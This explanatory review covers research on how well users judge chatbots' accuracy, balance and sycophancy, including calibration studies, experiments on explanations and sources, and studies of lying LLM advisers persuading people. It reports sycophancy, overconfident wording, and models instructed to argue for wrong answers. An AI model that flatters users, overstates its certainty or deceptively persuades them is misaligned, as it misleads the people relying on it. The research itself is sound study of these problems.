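# How well users can judge the balance and reliability of AI chatbots

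## What a user has to judge, and how the judgement is scored

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People use them to look up facts, write code, talk over a quarrel or argue about politics. By mid-2025 ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users, about one adult in ten worldwide (cited in Jaidka and Cai, 2026, *Why we believe chatbots*). Jaidka and Cai note that a search engine returns a list of pages for the reader to compare, while a chatbot gives one finished answer, often with no sign that other answers exist.

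Anyone who uses a chatbot forms a view of it, for example that it is accurate, that it is even-handed, or that it just agrees with the user. That view usually comes from the conversation itself. Researchers have begun to test by experiment how good such views are and what corrects them when they are wrong.

The worry that chatbots agree with users too readily comes partly from how companies build them. After a model has learned to continue text, people rate its replies, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Raters mostly prefer a clear and correct answer to a muddled one, so their approval is a convenient stand-in for quality. But a rater may also like an answer because it agrees with what they already think, and a favourable rating counts the same in training whatever the reason for it. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026)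 reviews 70 papers on the subject and reports as an established explanation that this training teaches a model to produce answers people approve of, which are not always accurate.

### Accuracy, balance and sycophancy

A user may try to judge a chatbot's accuracy, balance or sycophancy, and they differ in whether anyone could mark the user's judgement right or wrong. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts or merits warrant. In everyday English the word implies insincere praise for gain, but most recent AI research uses it for a pattern in the output, regardless of motive.

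Accuracy is easy to score because a reply can be checked against a known fact, such as ethanol's boiling point of about 78 °C at sea level. Reliability is how often a chatbot is correct over many answers, and whether it stays correct when the user pushes back.

Balance means giving the considerations on each side of a question the weight they merit, whatever the user believes. There is no answer key for whether a city should ban cars from its centre. A user can check parts of a reply, but that may not help much in judging its balance. If a reply made ten true statements about air quality but left out what some shopkeepers and disabled residents stand to lose, a user who looked up every sentence would find no error.

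Sycophancy is even harder to notice during a conversation, because it is a matter of how the answer changes with the person asking. Suppose a user complains about a colleague and the chatbot takes the user's side. The colleague may have been at fault, so to judge whether the reply was sycophantic, the user would want to know what the chatbot would have said if the colleague had told the story. Researchers can compare the chatbot's replies to both versions, but the user has seen only the reply to their own.

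Ye and colleagues sort sycophantic behaviour by whether it targets the user's position or the user as a person. In factual sycophancy, the position is a checkable claim, and the chatbot endorses a user's error or abandons a correct answer under pressure. Such claims have an answer key, which may be why 44 of the 70 papers study the open form of factual sycophancy. Social sycophancy is directed at the person, including their actions, choices and self-image. Examples are inflated praise for a weak essay and endorsement of conduct that most people would call wrong. Opinions and values fall between the two, since they are positions but have no answer key.

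Without an answer key, researchers need some other standard. One group measured how much more affirming chatbots' responses were than those of ordinary people. Another compared how far a chatbot moves towards the user's stated view with how far an ideally rational reasoner would move on the same evidence. Both standards are debatable, and researchers disagree about how to define and measure sycophancy in general. They have also studied its subtle forms less than its overt ones. Ye and colleagues found only one paper on replies that affirm a user's competence indirectly, for instance by lowering the standard for feedback.

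### Calibration, discrimination and reliance

Where there is an answer key, researchers can score the user's judgement as well as the chatbot's answer. They show the answer, ask the user how likely it is to be right, and then compare the replies with the key. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers to which a user gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. A common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence within each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

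ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. For example, a user might give 90% confidence to 60 of 100 answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, where 0 would be perfect. Because the formula uses absolute values, the ECE does not show whether the user was too trusting or too wary. In this example, average confidence was 78% and accuracy was 69%, so the user was too trusting.

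Discrimination is the ability to place more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the user gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The user in the example has an AUC of about 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

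A user can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone who knows that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and so gives every answer 80% confidence, has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5, because they know how reliable the chatbot is overall but not which answers to doubt. Someone who gives 95% confidence to each of 80 right answers and 85% to each of 20 wrong ones has a perfect AUC of 1. But if each confidence level forms its own bin, their ECE is 0.21, because they are far too confident in the wrong answers.

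Confidence is an attitude, but the practical outcome often depends on whether the user accepts the answer. Overreliance is accepting a chatbot's wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting its right ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that the user accepts 76 of the right ones and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Overreliance is then 15 out of 20, or 75%, and underreliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

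The two rates have different denominators, and an overall score can hide this. The user in the example made the correct decision on 81 of 100 answers, accepting 76 right ones and rejecting 5 wrong ones. Accepting every answer without reading it would have produced 80 correct decisions, only one fewer. The overreliance rate does not show how often the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot improved to 95 right answers in 100 and overreliance stayed at 75%, the user would accept about 4 wrong answers instead of 15, even though their judgement had not improved.

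How much people say they trust AI is a poor guide to how they use it. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which about two in three regularly used AI, but fewer than half said they were prepared to trust it. Similarly, a person may rate a chatbot as slanted and still be persuaded by it. The rating measures perceived objectivity, which is how objective or unbiased users say the chatbot was, usually on a scale after the conversation. Influence is the change that the conversation causes in their beliefs, confidence or intentions. Questions about balance have no agreed correct answers to score ratings against, so an experimenter can instead give some people a one-sided chatbot and others a balanced one. If both groups rate their chatbot as equally objective, their ratings don't reflect the real difference in balance.

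All of these scores need a standard from outside the conversation, and in daily life there often isn't one. Araujo (2026), in *Unpacking the dynamics of generative AI use in our daily lives*, describes calibrated trust as trust that matches what a system can and cannot do, and asks what that could mean for a chatbot that people use for almost everything. The chatbot's trustworthiness may vary with the purpose, the wording of a request or the release of a new model. In the extreme case, one would have to assess each answer separately for each user.

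### What a layperson can know about an expert

Users judging a chatbot face an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form, in which two apparent experts disagree and a novice must decide which to believe while remaining a novice. Goldman lists five sources of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

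Chatbots give users plenty of arguments. However, much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge, rather than exoteric ones, which a novice can check. A novice may still learn something indirectly by watching two experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some sign of who knows more. An ordinary chat has no second expert. The user can ask the chatbot for objections to its own answer, but those objections come from the same source whose competence is in doubt.

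Goldman allows that a quick and smooth reply may suggest mastery, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses reply just as smoothly without the knowledge. The warning is more serious for chatbots because nearly all their answers are smooth. Jaidka and Cai cite experiments in which people judged the same statements to be truer when the font was easier to read. They add that wrong answers may come in the same assured tone as correct ones.

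Agreement from others looks like a stronger kind of evidence, and Goldman shows with a little probability theory when it is worthless. Suppose X believes a hypothesis H, and Y then agrees. How much Y's agreement should add depends on this ratio:

P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. The extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so the number of followers is no reason to believe the guru. Someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time is also uninformative if they agree with 40% of X's true beliefs and 40% of X's false ones.

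Goldman's reasoning about experts who echo one another also applies to a chatbot that echoes its user. Suppose a chatbot endorses 90% of a user's true beliefs and 30% of the false ones. The ratio is 3, so a user who is 50% confident in a belief should become 75% confident when the chatbot agrees. If it endorses 90% of both, its agreement should not change the user's confidence at all. The chatbot's reply may be identical in the two cases. They differ in how often the chatbot endorses false beliefs, and a user who doesn't know which of their beliefs are false has no direct way to find that out.

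Third-party appraisals and evidence of interests lie mostly outside the chat. Independent tests can partly serve the purpose for a chatbot that degrees and licences serve for a doctor, but the user has to find them and know which ones are reliable. People rarely open even a source that is one click away. In a tracking study of 900 American adults that Jaidka and Cai describe, people who saw an AI-generated summary on a search page clicked on a source cited in it in only 1% of visits, though the rate inside a chatbot may differ. Conclusions can also vary with the interests behind them. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader can often find out who paid for a paper. Digital platforms that offer chatbots have goals of their own too, as Araujo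 notes, and users may not be sure whether they are trusting the program or the company behind it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. He argues that novices can use them, even though judging past answers seems to take expertise they lack, because a statement that only experts can judge at first (esoteric) can later become one that anyone can check (exoteric). Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who cannot diagnose an engine can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

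Users sometimes get ground-truth feedback on a chatbot's answer, meaning they learn from outside the conversation whether it was right. For example, they can run code it wrote or cook a recipe it suggested. They may never be able to check in this way its advice about whether to forgive a brother, or its account of the case for a tax. A chatbot's good record with code is also weak evidence that such advice or accounts are reliable.

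### Naive realism and the bias blind spot

When people lack better evidence, they judge who is objective by a rule of thumb that social psychologists described well before chatbots existed. Under what is called naive realism, people believe they see the world as it is, so they expect other reasonable people with the same information to agree with them, and they assume that something is distorting the view of anyone who doesn't. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) asked 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups about the reasons behind their own and other people's views on abortion. Both camps thought their own views owed less to ideology than the other side's did, and they also thought themselves less ideological than others on their own side.

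Later work found people more generous towards those who share their views. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) reports a survey on American policy towards Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001. Respondents chose one of five positions, then rated how much various views rested on good reasons and how much on biases. They considered people who shared their position as objective as other respondents considered themselves. They saw more bias behind the position they found next most acceptable, and much more behind the one they liked least.

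In a second study, Stanford students read an anonymous fellow student's opinions on ten issues. The more they disagreed with these opinions, the less they attributed them to good reasons relative to biases (a correlation of −0.47). Disagreement was mainly linked to seeing fewer good reasons (−0.58), and only weakly to seeing more bias (0.18). Naive realism would predict that a chatbot's reply will seem objective to users when it agrees with them, and that a balanced reply may seem slanted. This prediction extrapolates from how people judge other people, so it needs to be tested in experiments with chatbots.

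The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight well-documented biases in neutral language to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they themselves and the average American showed each one. On a nine-point scale, the students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. The gap was smaller when another class compared themselves with their classmates (5.05 against 5.85). In addition, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport said they were less biased than the people around them.

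Learning about a bias did not lead most people to see it in themselves. In a further experiment, 91 students rated themselves against other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Of the 79, only 24% accepted that their ratings had been too flattering, while 63% stood by them and 13% thought they had been too modest.

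Vanity can explain only part of this, because people readily admit to some faults. The students in the second class rated themselves no better than their classmates on procrastination or fear of public speaking. Pronin and colleagues argue that people admit to the failings they can notice in themselves. People can't notice most biases in themselves, so someone who wonders whether they have been biased looks inward, finds no sign of it and concludes that they were fair, but judges other people by what they do and what they stand to gain. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross call this the introspection illusion. It is a reason to be cautious about asking users whether a chatbot has swayed them, since a user may sincerely answer no and be wrong.

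People sometimes suspect themselves of bias. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross expect this suspicion to be strongest when someone disagrees with a whole group, particularly one that is better informed and holds a variety of views. A user talking privately with a chatbot is not usually in that position.

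## Confidence in single factual answers: the calibration gap experiments

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers to factual questions with the model's own confidence. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

The questions came from two public collections. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level, and TriviaQA has trivia questions with short answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the trivia.

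A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the researchers used these probabilities to measure the model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 1. If C then had a probability of 0.46, the model was 46% confident in C. For a trivia question, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities.

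The researchers chose 350 multiple-choice questions for each model and 336 trivia questions so that model confidence was spread roughly evenly from low to high. This made the sets unusually hard. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% in a larger sample, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got 55% and 50% of their chosen questions right.

Each of the 301 participants, who were native English speakers living in the United States, rated 40 answers. They read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, they then chose an answer themselves. In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' default explanations. The other 179 took part in a second experiment with reworded explanations.

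This design leaves out much of ordinary chatbot use. Participants judged single answers without any conversation, and they hadn't expressed a view the model could flatter. Other researchers have tested whether people learn over repeated conversations and whether a warm tone changes what they accept.

### The two gaps

Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference in calibration error (ECE) between people and the model, and the discrimination gap as the difference in AUC. The "matched" columns come from the second experiment.

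| Answers from | ECE: model | ECE: people, default wording | ECE: people, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: people, default wording | AUC: people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

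On the multiple-choice questions, people were badly calibrated mainly because they were overconfident. They often gave high probabilities to answers from models that were right only about half the time. The calibration gap was much smaller for trivia. The discrimination gap was large in all three cases, and participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

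Participants had little knowledge of their own to draw on. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging the model's answers about it. Another experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), found that people who said they knew the topic well did worse on questions the chatbot got wrong, as did people who trusted the chatbot more.

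### Length and expressions of uncertainty

If an explanation sounds the same whether the model's confidence is 46% or 95%, even a careful reader can't tell how confident the model is, so a large discrimination gap need not mean that people read carelessly. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, and also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions had about 9 words and gave only the answer and the expression of confidence.

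Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest versions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a small study with a different task, found a similar pattern. Its 28 participants predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

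The expressions of uncertainty strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest for answers that began "I am not sure" and highest for those that began "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's own confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where it did. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match when the model's confidence was 65% or less, and "sure" when it was above 75%. In these ratings, both gaps were narrower for all three models.

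The researchers simulated this on existing data and chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on those same data, so the figures in the table are somewhat too favorable. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the ECE was 0.203, both still better than with the default wording. An additional experiment with 81 people and a different way of rewording the explanations gave similar results.

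Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers more accurate. They could tell when an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know the right one. Outside an experiment, a user could look it up.

The remedy also works only if the stated confidence is justified, since people respond to "I am sure" either way. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why default explanations sound too certain. First, the people who rate replies during training may prefer detailed, convincing ones. Second, once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

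### Overconfidence in newer models

GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 are long out of date. Newer models are far more accurate, but it is less clear whether their confidence is a better guide to their accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to give their confidence as a number. Average confidence was 88%, and average accuracy was 79%.

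The models were most overconfident on hard questions, where users most need a warning. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They had to guess the person's age at death and say how likely the guess was to be right within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34% and the true probability was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, the models were underconfident, with average confidence of 81% and a true probability of 92%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

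Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better. On the life-expectancy test, the correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, against 0.48 for the other models. Later tests suggest progress has been uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models, and two of them were better calibrated than the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, and for five of them, stated confidence was no useful guide to whether they were right.

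Asking a chatbot how sure it is can also mislead users. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer when it was presented as their own and when it was presented as the user's. All the models were more confident in answers presented as their own, and their confidence in those answers was also worse calibrated.

Most users never ask a chatbot for a numerical confidence rating, so they can judge its confidence only from its wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models to answer MMLU questions in five languages and express how certain they were of each answer. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 18% in Mandarin and about 15% on average. The smaller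 Llama model was wrong about half the time when it used strong wording.

The researchers then showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Multiplying these rates by the models' error rates gives an estimate of how often a person would accept a strongly worded wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because they combine two different sets of questions.

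The Japanese results also show that more hedging does not necessarily help. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the bilingual participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese. If hedges are routine in a language, readers have less reason to treat one as a warning. Models rarely express certainty or doubt unless prompted, and people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

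### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As models improve, users will accept fewer wrong answers in total but may catch a smaller share of those that remain. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output in high-stakes settings, cites evidence that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets.

Checking also becomes less worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a person who reviews an AI's output. Let p be the probability that the AI makes an error, and q(e) the probability that a person who makes effort e detects it. Then:

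P(an error gets through) = p × (1 − q(e))

The probability that a check prevents an error is the chatbot's error rate multiplied by the user's chance of detecting an error, which depends on their effort. Suppose a user who checks answers detects half of all errors. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, one check in 10 prevents an error. If it is wrong 1% of the time, only one in 200 does. The paper proves that if an employer pays reviewers only for the accuracy of the result, the pay needed to keep them making any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Someone using a chatbot at home has a similar reason to stop checking when errors are rare.

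Even experts who keep checking will raise many false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts had an AUC of 0.77, far above that of Steyvers's participants, but they caught only 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At these rates, if 30 of 100 assessments were wrong, the experts would object to about 13 wrong ones and 7 correct ones. If only one were wrong, they would object to about 10 correct ones and would more likely than not miss the wrong one.

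The remaining errors may also be inherently harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when people train and review AI systems, the errors that survive will be the kind people miss. The paper is about AI-generated research, but chatbots also learn from human ratings, and raters can't penalise mistakes they don't notice.

A better AI may not improve results if people misjudge what it can do. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers divide limited effort among projects that they complete with an AI. A better AI improves the joint results if workers judge its ability correctly, but if they overrate it, they may withdraw so much effort that a better AI makes the results worse over some range. The model shows that this is possible in theory, but not how common it is.

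### Explanations, passages and sources

An obvious remedy is to give users more information for checking an answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check 15 details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by an AI.

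People reached correct judgements fastest with the AI explanations, taking 25 seconds on average, compared with 33 seconds with the paragraphs and 46 with the full article. Neither overall accuracy (81%, 83% and 86% respectively) nor confidence differed significantly between the groups. However, people with AI explanations accepted 87% of the details, although only about 70% were right. People with the paragraphs accepted 65%, and those with the full article accepted 72%.

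The groups had similar accuracy scores but made very different errors. The acceptance and accuracy figures together imply that people with AI explanations accepted roughly 60% of the wrong details, against about 26% for people with the full article and 19% for people with the paragraphs. People with AI explanations made up for this by accepting nearly all of the right details, while people with the paragraphs rejected about one in six of them. The differences between the groups were largest for details that drew on several parts of an article, such as a summary of its main finding.

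The experiment probably shows AI explanations at their worst. Irons and colleagues prompted the AI to justify each detail, right or wrong, though it sometimes argued against the wrong ones. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they relied on these justifications as if they were checks.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of explanations chatbots give by default, along with links to sources. Each of 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Participants often accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

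| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The best format depends on how often the chatbot is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised users' accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 when the answer was wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, the explanation would improve users' overall accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time, though users would still catch fewer of its errors. Some kinds of explanation may avoid this trade-off. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered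 by LLM Explanations* (2026), one of the formats tested led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than when they saw the solution alone.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Even this modest improvement may not be dependable. In another experiment with an assistant called Theta, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), inconsistencies lowered people's confidence but did not reliably change their accuracy.

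Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and suggest that sources help because they make checking easier, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. But most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who open sources may be more careful in other ways, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. Sources also raised people's confidence when Theta was wrong. For answers without an explanation, confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

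Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people answer questions in free conversation with ChatGPT. Participants almost always accepted ChatGPT's first answer when it was right, but they also ended up agreeing with 9 of its 13 wrong first answers. Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-ups, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source.

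## Advisers that are always wrong: do people learn without feedback?

A regular user sees hundreds of a chatbot's answers and might learn from experience how far to trust them, which people who judge single answers have little chance to do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether people learn this way, some with advisers that gave only wrong answers.

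Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two options, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers chose questions that many people get wrong. In one, participants had to say which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). In another, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say when the jar was half full (day 9). Participants in the first experiment got 49% of the questions right, about the same as guessing at random.

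Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. It was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

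The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed adviser in two and an unhelpful adviser in none. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

### With and without feedback

The 123 students in the first experiment were told the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt very unsure about, they switched to the adviser's answer 95% of the time if the adviser had been helpful, 80% if mixed and 61% if unhelpful. The researchers estimate that people this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance, so an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still had some influence.

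These students knew that the unhelpful adviser was unreliable. When asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave it 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the helpful adviser. They were less sure why the unhelpful adviser was wrong, and thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. Learning to trust the helpful adviser also made students likely to accept its mistakes. Its fifth answer was wrong for 24 students, and nearly all of them accepted it.

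In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations without feedback. The adviser's record now made no difference. Participants switched 90% of the time with helpful advisers, 88% with mixed ones and 89% with unhelpful ones.

When the unhelpful adviser disputed a right answer that participants felt sure of, they kept their answer almost half the time. But this did not make them any warier of the adviser on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

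The first two experiments took place at different times, and both used a fifth question on which people were easy to sway. The third corrected both weaknesses. It randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser argued for the wrong answer. Instead of having a conversation, some students saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The table shows the share of students who gave up their right answer.

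| Adviser's record | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, the students followed a helpful adviser about three times as often as an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more people than the one that had always been right. Each group had only about 50 people, so that difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the helpful adviser.

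Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it when they learn of errors. The results of the first experiment fit this conclusion. So does an earlier study of human advisers, *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), which found that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. But the table suggests that feedback can also build trust. Students who had seen the adviser proved right four times gave up a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had heard the same adviser without feedback. People can learn from feedback how reliable an adviser has been, but this does not protect them when a reliable adviser makes a mistake.

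### Hints and human advisers

Conversations persuaded people more often than hints did (42% against 17% overall). The adviser's record mattered for hints too, but only when people received feedback. So people may have learned only that this source tended to be right or wrong, as they might with a weather forecast, without forming any closer relationship with the adviser.

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the chatbot with human advisers. They recruited 386 American adults online, 263 to make decisions and 123 to act as advisers, with the same instructions to persuade. Everyone who made decisions received feedback. Over the five conversations, participants ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser defended the answer the participant already held. When the adviser disagreed with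 the participant in the first conversation, the participant switched to the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50%.

The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements, such as that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall", in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot.

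This may explain why a good record helped only the chatbot. On the fifth question, a helpful chatbot persuaded 90% of participants and a mixed one 55%, while a helpful human adviser persuaded 51% and a mixed one 45%. People may have learned that a human adviser had been right, but still found the next explanation unconvincing.

The 18-point gap between chatbots and humans is weak evidence that people trust an adviser more because it is an AI. Participants did not know which kind they had, though nearly all those with a chatbot guessed correctly. Those with a human adviser were split in their guesses, and the ones who guessed AI were persuaded about as often as the others in that group. The advisers' messages seem to have mattered more than whether people thought an AI wrote them.

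### Is the truth easier to defend?

People might cope without feedback if false answers were harder to argue for than true ones. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling conversations from all four experiments. They used only conversations in which the chatbot disagreed with the participant and its record gave no clue to whether it was right. The chatbot persuaded the participant in 81% of these conversations when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one.

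The advantage depended on how confident people were in their answers at the start. For those who were 50% confident, the researchers estimate that arguing for the truth made a difference of about one percentage point. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confident and right became harder to persuade. People usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, where the truth had almost no advantage. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

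True answers had no advantage in the hints, which suggests that discussion helps to expose weak arguments. The models sometimes exposed their own weak arguments by abandoning the answer they had to defend. This happened in 8% of the conversations where the answer was wrong, but in only one of the 1,467 where it was right. On the sourdough question, they abandoned the wrong answer more than half the time.

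Better models may remove some of this protection. GPT-5 did not give up in any of its 702 conversations. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded on the fifth question 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap between right and wrong answers was smaller for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Skilled persuaders may still be able to make a good case for either side. The chatbots may also have argued better for true answers because they would have given those answers anyway. If so, the truth would have no advantage on a question that the model gets wrong.

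### Flattery and resistance

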